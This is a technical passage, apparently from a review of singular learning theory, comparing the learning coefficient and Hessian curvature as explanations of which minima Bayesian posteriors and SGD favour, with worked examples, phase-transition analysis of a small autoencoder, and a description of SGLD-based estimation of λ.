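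With a uniform prior on x and y, integrating the posterior weight over x gives

∫ exp(−n(1 + y²)x²) dx = √(π/n) · 1/√(1 + y²).

The number of examples n appears only in a factor common to all values of y, so the posterior density at y = 0 is √2 times the density at y = 1 for every n. If λ differed by 1/2 between two minima, the odds between them would instead grow like √n, which is a thousand at a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

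More data does not concentrate the posterior on the flattest point. If y ranges from −1 to 1, the half of the valley nearest y = 0 holds 55% of the posterior mass at every n. Replacing x with a hundred coordinates raises the odds for y = 0 over y = 1 to 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, but they still do not depend on n.

The same calculation works for a smooth valley of any shape. Let r be the number of curved directions, L₀ the loss along the valley, and H⊥(s) the r-by-r Hessian across the valley at the point s. A part A of the valley then has a posterior mass close to

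exp(−n·L₀) · (2π/n)^(r/2) · ∫_A φ(s)/√(det H⊥(s)) ds,

where φ is the prior density and ds measures length or volume along the valley. Taking minus the logarithm shows that every part has λ = r/2. The curvature and the prior enter only through the integral, which sets the constant term.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*, prove the limit behind this formula for densities proportional to exp(−L/T). As the temperature T falls, which corresponds to n growing, the density along the valley approaches a multiple of 1/√(det H⊥). They assume that the minima form a compact smooth surface and that the loss rises quadratically away from it. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, obtain the same limit for losses of the form |F(w)|²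 and show that the error shrinks at least as fast as √T. Their proof requires the matrix of first derivatives of F to have full rank at every minimum. Neither result includes a prior, but a smooth prior just multiplies the density. Both treat the loss as fixed, whereas the real posterior uses the average loss on n examples. If all points in the valley compute the same function, using the average introduces a random factor that can vary along the valley but does not grow with n.

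### Changing coordinates

The curvature in this example depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing x by z = x·√(1 + y²) turns the loss into z², which is equally curved everywhere. Replacing x by t = x·(1 + y²) instead makes y = 1 the flatter point.

| Coordinate across the valley | Loss | Curvature at y = 0 | Curvature at y = 1 | λ | Odds for y = 0 over y = 1 with a uniform prior in these coordinates |
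|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1 + y²)·x² | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| z | z² | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| t | t²/(1 + y²) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.71 |

The odds differ because a uniform prior in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another. A uniform prior on x and y becomes a density proportional to 1/√(1 + y²) in z and y. With that prior, the odds return to √2 even though the curvature in z is constant. Posterior mass stays the same only if the prior changes with the coordinates. A preference that looks like an effect of curvature in one set of coordinates can then look like an effect of the prior in another.

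The splitting lemma argument already relied on λ staying the same under such a change of variables. Lau and colleagues prove this for changes that are smooth and have a smooth inverse, and add that the volume V(ε) changes at every ε. If the inverse is not smooth, λ can change too. For example, substituting x = z³, whose inverse is not smooth at 0, turns x² into z⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6 if the prior is uniform in z. Lau and colleagues' lookup table example with λ = 1/16 depends on an eighth power in the same way.

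Multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the curvature of the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to build arbitrarily sharp copies of a network. They concluded that most notions of flatness cannot be applied directly to explain why networks predict well. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, prove that a broad class of continuous symmetries leads to minima with an unbounded Hessian trace.

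The simplest case is the loss ½(ab − 1)², whose minima form the curve ab = 1. The nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), while the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both. The posterior density per unit length is lower at the sharper point, but rescaling also lengthens the corresponding segment of the curve by exactly enough to compensate. With a uniform prior, the segment from a = 1 to a = 2 holds as much posterior mass as the segment from a = 10 to a = 20. A prior that penalises large weights shifts mass towards (1, 1). The rescaling objection therefore applies much more strongly to curvature at a single point than to posterior mass.

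### How gradient noise moves parameters along a valley

Training can favour flat parts of a valley much more strongly than the posterior does. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) solves a model of noisy learning in the same kind of valley. If the noise is equally strong along the valley and across it, the long-run distribution has the same form as the posterior. If the noise across the valley has κ times the variance of the noise along it, the density along the valley in this model is proportional to the curvature to the power −κ/2. In the example above, the odds for y = 0 over y = 1 are then 2^(κ/2), which rises from √2 at κ = 1 to about a thousand at κ = 20.

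In another simulation, the lowest point of a valley was slightly sharper than its surroundings. With weak noise, SGD settled at the lowest point. Stronger noise moved it to flatter points with a slightly higher loss, and very strong noise made it diverge.

Theorists have worked out the mechanism in most detail for label noise, in which training adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. In the simplest setup, the loss is ½(f − label)², where f is the network's output, the learning rate is η, each step uses one example, and the label noise has variance σ². When the network fits all the original labels exactly, the gradient on an example is the label noise times the gradient of f. The Hessian H at such a point is the average over examples of the outer product of the gradient of f with itself, so the covariance of the gradient noise is σ²H.

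A direction with curvature h thus receives noise of variance σ²·h, while the loss pulls the parameter back at a rate proportional to h. These effects cancel, so for a small learning rate the parameter fluctuates with the same variance, about ησ²/2, in every curved direction. The fluctuations raise the average loss by (ησ²/4)·tr H, where the trace tr H is the sum of the eigenvalues. Moving along the valley towards a smaller trace reduces this extra loss, and the averaged gradient pushes the parameter in that direction.

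In the example valley, the gradient exerts a force of −2y·x² on y. This force is zero at x = 0, but it averages −ησ²·y once x fluctuates. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the fluctuations in x reach a steady size within a few hundred steps, while y shrinks by about two thirds every ten thousand steps. Since the noise has no component along the valley, y decays to zero, whereas the posterior only makes y = 0 somewhat more probable than y = 1.

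Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved the first version of this result in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). A parameter setting with zero training error attracts label-noise SGD only if it locally minimises the average squared output gradient among such settings. At zero training error, this average is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Their analysis covers only small movements around one solution.

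Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis of label-noise SGD to long runs and to learning rates that are not tiny. They assume that the network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, that training starts near a solution, and that the learning rate η stays below a stability limit. Under these assumptions, label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)·R, where B is the batch size and R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian when η is small.

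Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, treat any type of noise over about 1/η² steps, in the limit of small η. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian rank is constant. Since λ is then half the rank at every point, their theorem applies exactly where λ gives no preference. Under label noise, the parameters move steadily towards a smaller trace. Under noise of equal strength in all directions, they wander along the surface with a drift towards a smaller pseudo-determinant. The general theorem implies a long-run density proportional to one over its square root, as in the Bayesian formula. (The corollary for this case prints a drift twice as large, apparently by mistake.)

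The trace and the determinant can rank points differently. Suppose one point in a valley has curvatures 1 and 9, and another has 4 and 4. The determinants are 9 and 16, so with a uniform prior the posterior density is higher at the first point. The traces are 10 and 8, so label noise favours the second. Label-noise SGD therefore does not sample from the posterior, even where both favour low curvature by some measure.

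### Experiments, and a case where the drift reverses

Blanc and colleagues tested the effect by trying to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise but fell to zero with it, over a much longer period, as one would expect from a slow drift among solutions that already fit the data.

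Damian and colleagues started with two ResNet18 image classifiers that fitted all the CIFAR-10 training labels but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. They then trained both with label noise, flipping each label with probability 0.2. In both cases the trace fell and the test accuracy rose. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it.

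This is good evidence that label noise moves a realistic network towards lower curvature, but Damian and colleagues did not estimate λ, which may also have fallen. Their theory implies that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) strengthen the bias towards a small trace. Lau and colleagues found that the same three changes lowered the estimated λ of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, so changing these settings does not distinguish between the two accounts.

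Ordinary SGD has no added label noise, so its gradient noise vanishes at a solution with zero loss on every example. Damian and colleagues point out that SGD then stays at that solution. For ordinary SGD, the mechanism therefore needs data that the network cannot fit exactly. Blanc and colleagues suggest that difficult data could supply the necessary noise, but leave a proof to future work. Damian and colleagues also construct an example in which the noise makes ordinary SGD cycle forever, so it cannot be steadily reducing the trace or any other fixed quantity there.

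Xu and colleagues show that noise can drive parameters towards sharper solutions. They study linear networks and assume, following earlier work, that SGD minimises the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared gradient on a batch. Among solutions of equal loss, the added term favours the one with the least gradient noise. That solution is also the flattest if the label noise is independent between outputs and has the same variance in each. Otherwise, a sharper solution can have less gradient noise.

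A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs learns to copy its inputs, which are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The smallest possible Hessian trace is 8, which their formula gives when the label noise is equal in both outputs. The trace rises to 18.7 when the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and to about 146 when they are 1 and 0.01, but all these solutions have λ = 2. The trace rises because large outgoing weights to the less noisy output add curvature without adding much gradient noise.

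Xu and colleagues likewise found sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven in experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The drift stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the examples. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, therefore describes the tendency towards flat regions as typical but reversible.

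### Why large learning rates limit the largest eigenvalue

Even without noise, the learning rate η limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.25 the limit is 8, so gradient descent in the example valley can settle only where |y| is below about 1.73.

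Beyond that point, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The force −2y·x² also grows, pushing y towards the flatter part of the valley until the oscillations die down. This force comes from the third-order terms of the loss, and the same review attributes the self-stabilising behaviour of larger networks to those terms. Damian and colleagues' penalty R combines this limit with the effect of label noise. When η is small, R is close to a quarter of the trace. As the largest eigenvalue approaches 2/η, R grows without bound and depends mainly on that eigenvalue.

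The stability limit does not make gradient descent tend towards flatness in general. As Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) recall in *Flatland*, the largest eigenvalue often rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near there. The limit also does not directly constrain λ, because two minima with the same eigenvalues have the same limit even if their higher-order terms differ.

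Galli and colleagues trained several image classifiers on 5,000 images each, using an adaptive method that chooses very large steps. With a squared loss and K classes, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can be no smaller than 2/K. Some runs reached this value early and then stalled near saddle points with a high training loss. Runs that passed through slightly sharper regions often reached a low training loss and a high test accuracy.

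Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, also find settings for two-layer ReLU networks in which some of the flattest solutions predict badly, so flatness alone does not guarantee good predictions. Algorithms that minimise sharpness fail in some of these settings but still find solutions that predict well in others.

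The evidence from valleys shows that λ alone cannot predict where training ends. It only partly supports the curvature account, because the quantity that SGD reduces depends on SGD's noise and may not be a measure of flatness. The theorems compare points with the same λ, so they do not show which account is correct when curvature and λ favour different solutions.

### Do all interpolating solutions have the same λ?

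If smooth valleys of constant λ were typical of large networks, degeneracy would explain little about which solution training reaches. A theorem about overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, suggests that they are. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) considers a network with d parameters, one output and a smooth activation function, trained with a squared loss on n examples with distinct inputs. If d is larger than n, the set of parameters with zero training loss is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension d − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

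In the proof, each of the n training errors is a function of the d parameters. By Sard's theorem, for almost every choice of labels, the gradients of these errors are linearly independent at every solution. The errors can then serve as n of the d coordinates, and the training loss is the sum of their squares. Every solution therefore has n positive Hessian eigenvalues, λ = n/2 and m = 1. With k outputs, λ is kn/2. A network with ten outputs that fits 50,000 images would have λ = 250,000 at every solution, whether that solution predicts well or badly on new images.

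The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, whose activation is not smooth, or classifiers whose cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. It also requires that exact solutions exist, which Cooper proves for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and whose activation resembles a smoothed ReLU. Cooper's follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), says that practical networks usually have fewer parameters than such a network and that theorists know less about their losses. Cooper expects exact solutions to exist even when the layers are much narrower.

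The word "generically" in the theorem excludes singular points, where the gradients of the errors are linearly dependent. For example, suppose a linear network has one training example with input 1 and one hidden unit, whose incoming weight is p and whose two outgoing weights are q₁ and q₂. If both labels are zero, the loss is p²·(q₁² + q₂²). Solutions with p = 0 then generally have λ = 1/2, while those with q₁ = q₂ = 0 and p ≠ 0 have λ = 1. Changing the first label to 0.1 leaves only a smooth curve of solutions, all with λ = 1. Points with p = 0 are no longer solutions, but their loss is only 0.01, so the large region around them still counts as good at tolerances well above 0.01. The theorem thus determines λ in the limit of zero tolerance, but the tolerance that matters in practice may be much larger.

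Training can also end at singular points. Li and colleagues study a linear model with d coefficients, each of the form uⱼ² − vⱼ². The true rule uses only s of these coefficients. Label-noise SGD recovers the rule from on the order of s·log d examples, whereas gradient descent from a large initialisation needs a number proportional to d. The drift ends where uⱼ and vⱼ are zero for every coefficient the rule doesn't use, which is on the boundary of the smooth surface.

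The Hessian rank drops there from n to s if s < n < d. With Gaussian inputs, however, one can calculate that λ for the training loss is still n/2. The loss depends only on the differences uⱼ² − vⱼ², and the volume of parameter settings that give a particular difference has a logarithmic peak at zero, which is too weak to change the exponent. In this model, label noise lowers the trace and eventually the rank without lowering λ.

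A defender of the degeneracy account can reply that λ is defined at minima of the population loss (the average loss over the data distribution), not the training loss. Most solutions that fit a finite training set are not minima of the population loss, so the constant value n/2 is not their λ in this sense. Cooper's condition that parameters outnumber examples also fails with unlimited data.

The population loss can have a much less uniform set of minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes this set for two-layer networks with more units than the target needs. With unlimited data covering the whole input space and a suitable smooth activation, the set is a connected union of flat subspaces. The subspaces can have different learning coefficients, as in the earlier example of tanh networks with a dead or a copied unit.

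This reply restores differences in λ but connects them less directly to training. SGD computes its steps from the training examples, so the shape of the population loss can affect SGD only to the extent that the training loss has a similar shape at the scale on which the parameters move.

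## How the posterior's favoured solution changes as data grows

The solutions compared so far mostly had equal loss, but often one solution fits the data better while another has more good parameters around it. Which one holds more posterior mass then depends on the number of examples n, because the n·L term in the free energy eventually outgrows all the others. The solution with more good parameters around it can hold more mass when n is small, but the more accurate one must hold more once n is large enough. Both accounts predict this order, but they differ on when the switch happens and how it scales.

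### Two conditions for a switch

A phase is a region of parameter space in which one kind of solution accounts for most of the posterior mass. Let α be the roomier phase and β the more accurate one, and let Δ stand for the value at β minus the value at α, so that ΔL is negative. Each phase has a free energy of about n·L + λ·log n + c, where c collects the slowly varying and constant terms. The two phases hold equal mass when their free energies are equal:

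n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0.

The critical sample size is the n that solves this equation. If Δc is zero, the equation becomes n/log n = Δλ/|ΔL|. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives the equivalent form log(n)/n = −ΔL/Δλ.

In a regular model both phases have λ = d/2, so the log n terms cancel. With equal prior densities, what remains is the curvature version:

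n·ΔL + ½·Δ(log det H) = 0.

When two solutions have the same learning coefficient λ but different curvature, the critical sample size is a constant divided by the loss gap, so a gap ten times smaller means the switch needs exactly ten times as much data. When λ differs, the switch needs more than ten times as much. The table compares a learning coefficient gap of 1 with a curvature gap chosen to give the same critical sample size in the first row.

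| Loss gap | Switch if Δλ = 1 and Δc = 0 | Switch if ½·Δ(log det H) = 6.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 647 | 647 |
| 0.001 | 9,120 | 6,470 |
| 0.0001 | 117,000 | 64,700 |

The difference in scaling is modest, and detecting it would require several pairs of solutions with known loss gaps. The two versions differ more in how the odds change before the switch. In the curvature version, the odds in favour of the roomier phase fall with every added example. In the degeneracy version, they first rise, because Δλ·log n grows faster than n·|ΔL| until n reaches Δλ/|ΔL|. For the first row of the table, the odds for α peak at about 37 to 1 at 100 examples and fall to even at 647. An experiment could look for this initial rise, but it happens at small n, where the free-energy formula is least reliable.

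With more than two phases, the one with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) shows that if parameter space is divided into K regions, the total free energy is within log K of the lowest regional free energy. As the sample size n grows, the posterior jumps from one region to another. According to the same paper, these jumps make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong.

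Some phases do not hold the most posterior mass at any n. Chen and colleagues show that if the constants are equal and several phases dominate in succession, each switch must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. A phase that would break this pattern never dominates. If β has a lower λ and a lower constant as well as a lower loss, it dominates at every n, so there is no switch.

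### Energy, entropy and the Laplace approximation

Zhang and colleagues developed the curvature version by analogy with physics, where a system at a given temperature balances low energy against high entropy. In their account, the training error is the energy and the width of a minimum supplies the entropy. They let the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together at a fixed ratio, and obtain a free energy per example of

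u + (d/n)·(p − s), with s = −(1/2d)·Σ log hᵢ.

Here u is the average training error, p is the prior's penalty per parameter, and hᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues. The ratio of parameters to examples, d/n, acts as the temperature. When parameters outnumber examples, a wide minimum can hold more posterior mass than a narrower one with lower training error. This remains true as n tends to infinity, as long as d grows equally fast.

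The critical sample size is then proportional to the number of parameters. If the entropy gap is 0.05 per parameter and the error gap is 0.01, the switch comes at five examples per parameter, or 5 million examples for a network with a million parameters. If the gap in λ is also 0.05 per parameter, the degeneracy version puts the switch at about 92 million examples for the same network. Both critical sample sizes grow with the network, so a later switch in larger networks would be consistent with both accounts.

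In their experiment on images of aeroplanes and cars, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 SGD solutions. Solutions with higher entropy s tended to make fewer errors on 2,000 new images. Because all 50 had zero training error, the experiment tested the relation between width and prediction but not the competition between width and training accuracy.

The formula for s fails if any eigenvalue is zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper treatment would require the full volume of the basin. Murfet and colleagues object to the Laplace approximation behind the formula, and their comparison of the volume V at tolerance t with t^(d/2) shows what goes missing. With r curved directions, it gives

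−log(V/t^(d/2)) = ((d − r)/2)·log t + ½·Σ log hᵢ + constant,

where the sum covers the curved directions. Once they discard the near-zero eigenvalues, Zhang and colleagues' entropy reproduces the sum and leaves out the first term. Setting t = 1/n, as the posterior does, turns that term into −½·log n for each flat direction. At their 500 training images this is about 3.1 per direction. Two minima with the same number of flat directions receive the same correction, so the formula can still rank them. It goes wrong when the numbers differ. Chen and colleagues make the same objection and regard n·L + λ·log n as the correct form of the competition between energy and entropy.

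Zhang and colleagues also argue that an entropy based on the determinant does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The valley (1 + y²)·x² is a counterexample, because stretching x changes its curvature.

A later version of the physical analogy avoids the Hessian. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) uses the entropy of the distribution of weights that SGD visits, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. This entropy is defined even where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. But both curvature and degeneracy affect it, so we cannot tell from it which of them matters.

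### Solutions with equal loss

If ΔL is zero, accuracy no longer forces the favoured solution to change. Two minima that compute the same function also have the same loss on every dataset, so n·L_n cancels exactly. The earlier results for equal loss then apply: the advantage of a smaller λ grows with n, while the advantage of gentler curvature stays fixed. Levine describes this growing advantage as the theory's version of the idea that learning favours simpler solutions, where simplicity means a small λ rather than few parameters.

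Two solutions can also have equal expected loss but compute different functions. On any dataset, one of them will fit slightly better by chance. The difference in their average losses is of order 1/√n, and the free energy multiplies it by n. The result is a random term of order √n, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, work out the consequences for a finite number of such solutions. The usual theory does not apply, because its condition on the variance of the log-likelihood requires all the best parameters to give the same distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe assume that the condition holds around each solution separately, and derive an expected free energy of

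n·L − μ·√n + λ̂·log n − (m̂ − 1)·log log n + a bounded term.

The term −μ·√n appears because most posterior mass goes to whichever solution fits the sample best. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the solutions' learning coefficients, each weighted by the probability that its solution fits best. If there were a unique best function, the smallest λ would replace this average.

One example is a model that can produce only a rising or a falling S-shaped curve. The true curve climbs from 0 to 1, stays level, and comes back down symmetrically, so the best rising curve and the best falling curve have the same expected loss. Both also have λ = 1. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the log odds between them have a calculated typical size of 4.4·√n, or 44 at a hundred examples. At that point, a gap of ½ in λ would contribute only 2.3. The log odds follow a random walk as examples arrive,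 so the leading solution can change repeatedly even though neither is better.

The √n term does not always dominate at realistic sample sizes, because its coefficient is small when the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a gap of 5 in λ, for example, the λ term is larger up to about 420,000 examples.

Near ties behave similarly until n is large enough. If the expected losses differ by 0.001 and the coefficient is 0.1, random sampling variation outweighs the true difference in loss until n reaches about 10,000. A critical sample size is therefore a typical value, and the switch may come earlier or later in any particular dataset.

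### Pentagons and hexagons in a small autoencoder

Chen and colleagues tested the switching condition by sampling the posterior of a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It compresses six input values, x, into two hidden units and outputs ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Each example has one non-zero input, which is equally likely to be any of the six and has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

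Each column of W is a point in the plane that represents one input. For this network, Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected loss and found that regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. The same polygons appear as plateaus in the loss when SGD trains the network. Two of them matter most for the posterior:

- In the hexagon, all six columns lie at distance 1.32 from the origin, 60 degrees apart, with biases of −0.62. The network reproduces every input approximately, and the loss is 0.04819.
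- In the pentagon, five columns lie at distance 1.17 with biases of −0.28, and the network ignores the sixth input. The loss is 0.06874.

The pentagon reproduces its five inputs with an average squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. But the pentagon outputs zero whenever the sixth input is active, so its average squared error for that input is 1/3.

Rotating the whole polygon doesn't change the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 parameter directions can affect it. At the hexagon all 17 do, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, both coordinates of the sixth column can change slightly, and its bias can take a range of negative values, without affecting the output. That leaves 14 directions that affect the loss, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

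The prior was a standard normal distribution, which penalises half the sum of the squared parameters. This sum is larger at the hexagon, and Chen and colleagues used the difference as the constant, Δc = 6.37767 − 3.62417 = 2.7535. The switching condition becomes

−0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.7535 = 0,

and the solution is n = 601.

They then drew 3,000 samples from the posterior for each of ten datasets at each sample size. They classified each sample by counting its positive biases and the corners of the smallest polygon enclosing the six columns. They also checked clusters of samples by eye at several sample sizes. The pentagon had the most posterior mass up to about 600 examples, and the hexagon had the most from about 700.

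A variant of the pentagon gives the sixth input a small positive bias, which lowers the loss to 0.06180 but raises λ to 8.5. The hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss, so the formula predicts that the variant never dominates. The variant appeared in the samples only at low probability.

The experiment is usable only over a limited range of dataset sizes. Below 400 examples, many samples did not resemble any known polygon. At 4,000 examples, most sampling runs stayed near the polygon where they started, so they no longer measured posterior mass. Within this range, the curves show one clear switch, in the predicted order. The formula places the initial rise in the pentagon's odds at about 73 examples, which is below the range the experiment can test.

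### A missing factor of one half

The match between 601 and the sampled range depends on whether the sampler kept a factor of ½ in the likelihood. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½·‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the network's output, and describe sampling from the posterior with this likelihood, but the loss in their switching condition is the average of ‖x − f(x)‖², without the ½. If the sampler kept the ½, the loss gap in the free energy is 0.010275, and the same formula predicts a switch at 1,317, about twice the sampled value.

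The constant also leaves out curvature. Chen and colleagues say the constant terms are not well understood and assume the prior makes the leading contribution. For these two polygons, symmetry splits each Hessian into small blocks, so one can calculate the curvature from their loss formula. With the loss as printed, the non-zero eigenvalues have a geometric mean of 0.31 at the pentagon and 0.26 at the hexagon. The table shows how the predicted switch depends on which terms the formula includes.

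| Terms included | Loss as printed | Loss with the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, λ and prior | 601 | 1,317 |
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss and prior | 134 | 268 |
| Loss, λ, prior and curvature | 417 | 834 |

Halving the loss has the same effect on the expected free energy as halving the number of examples, so the predicted number of examples at which the favoured solution changes should exactly double. Predictions that use λ without curvature do not exactly double. Rescaling the loss changes every non-zero eigenvalue, and the hexagon has three more non-zero eigenvalues than the pentagon, so the constant term must change too. A formula with Δλ·log n but no curvature term therefore gives the right leading behaviour but is incomplete at finite n.

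The predictions in the last row are probably too high, because they assume that the pentagon's free parameters can range over the whole prior. But the sixth column must stay short enough not to disturb the other outputs, and its bias must be negative. These limits reduce the pentagon's mass, so the switch happens with less data. It is hard to say how much less, because a few hundred examples barely penalise small violations of the limits.

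The sampled range of 600 to 700 lies below 834 but well above 417, so it fits the stated likelihood better than the printed loss. If the sampler did keep the ½, dropping it made the prediction too early, while ignoring curvature and the limits on the free parameters made it too late. The close agreement at 601 would be partly a coincidence. This reconstruction relies on a Gaussian approximation that is rough at such small n.

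Random sampling of the data adds further uncertainty. It typically moves the switch in a single dataset by an estimated 200 to 300 examples, based on the two polygons' errors on individual examples. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this variation but does not remove it. The experiment supports the direction of the switch and its order of magnitude but cannot confirm the constants.

### What the switch says about curvature

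The hexagon is slightly flatter on average than the pentagon in the directions where the loss rises, so gentler curvature does not explain the pentagon's early lead. The hexagon's pseudo-determinant, the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, is also about 640 times smaller with the loss as printed. By that measure, the hexagon's curvature advantage outweighs its prior penalty, and the hexagon is also more accurate, so the posterior should not switch between the two solutions.

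Without a log n term, a difference in determinants could put the switch at n = 601 only if the hexagon's determinant were about 2 × 10⁸ times the pentagon's. This ratio is 601³, because each of the three directions that are curved only at the hexagon would have to contribute a factor of n. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the number of flat directions matters and that a product of non-zero eigenvalues cannot replace it.

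The switch from pentagon to hexagon is much weaker evidence that degeneracy matters in ways the Hessian can't capture. Both polygons are minimally singular, so λ is exactly half the Hessian rank, and counting zero eigenvalues also gives 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. Smith and Le's repaired determinant, which adds the prior's constant to every eigenvalue, includes this count automatically and gives nearly the same predictions as the last row of the table. With that determinant, the curvature account can explain the switch without singular learning theory.

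Chen and colleagues also sampled smaller autoencoders. With four inputs, the square reproduces every input perfectly and, as expected, dominates at every sample size. With five inputs, the posterior switches from a square to a pentagon. At the square, unlike at the other polygons, the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so there is no single Hessian from which to determine λ. The loss is therefore not analytic there, and Watanabe's theory does not strictly apply. Chen and colleagues list four possible values of λ, from 4 to 5.5. With their printed losses and prior terms, the predicted switch falls between about 190 and 380 examples, depending on the value. This switch involves more than ordinary zero eigenvalues, but it does not test the kind of higher-order degeneracy seen in x² + y⁴.

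The posterior can also move between phases when something other than n changes. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* gives an example of a transition that depends on a setting of the prior, with different learning coefficients on either side. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) varies a temperature that controls how concentrated the posterior is, and finds peaks in the posterior's fluctuations near transitions. It describes the posterior as settling on lower-dimensional regions where the model uses fewer degrees of freedom. A count of flat directions could describe these regions equally well.

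A decisive test would need two phases with the same Hessian eigenvalues but different learning coefficients, such as the earlier sums of 100 copies of x² + y⁶ and of x² + y⁴. If the second sum's loss is lower by 0.01 and the prior is flat, the curvature account predicts that the posterior favours the second sum at every sample size. The exact integrals show that it favours the first sum until about 7,700 examples, because the first sum's learning coefficient is lower by 100/12, or about 8.3. No one appears to have sampled a transition of this kind in a neural network.

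## What an estimated learning coefficient measures at finite precision

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so comparing the two accounts in trained networks relies on estimates. λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, but an estimate uses a finite dataset and a finite number of sampling steps. In a quadratic basin, the estimate is a count of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold.

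### From a rise in loss to λ

Lau and colleagues estimate λ at a trained parameter setting w* in three steps.

1. Draw parameters w from a density proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n. The second term keeps the samples near w*, and a larger γ keeps them closer.
2. Average L_n(w) over the samples and subtract L_n(w*).
3. Multiply this mean rise in loss by nβ.

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by about ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampling density weights this volume by exp(−nβε), so the rise in loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and the third step recovers λ. With β = 1/log n, the average of n·L_n also matches the leading terms of the free energy, n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n.

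The samples' loss is not always close to the minimum. For 100,000 examples, nβ is 8,686, so an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to a mean rise in loss of 0.115. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) reports an average estimate of 373 for small networks trained on handwritten digits, with nβ set to 10,000. The mean rise was therefore 0.037, more than twice the trained networks' loss of 0.016.

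Watanabe's theory restricts the samples to a bounded neighbourhood, which is hard to enforce in a large network. The Gaussian term replaces this restriction. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it gives the same λ under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved this.

### Running the sampler

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise. Each step moves the parameters by

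(s/2)·(−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w* − w)) + Gaussian noise of variance s,

where s is the step size and L_batch is the loss on a small batch. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The estimator also works with other samplers. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses the No-U-Turn sampler.

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. Cai calculates that a moderately large step turns the correct value of 0.5 for the loss u² into 0.526. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding all earlier samples. They warn that even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.

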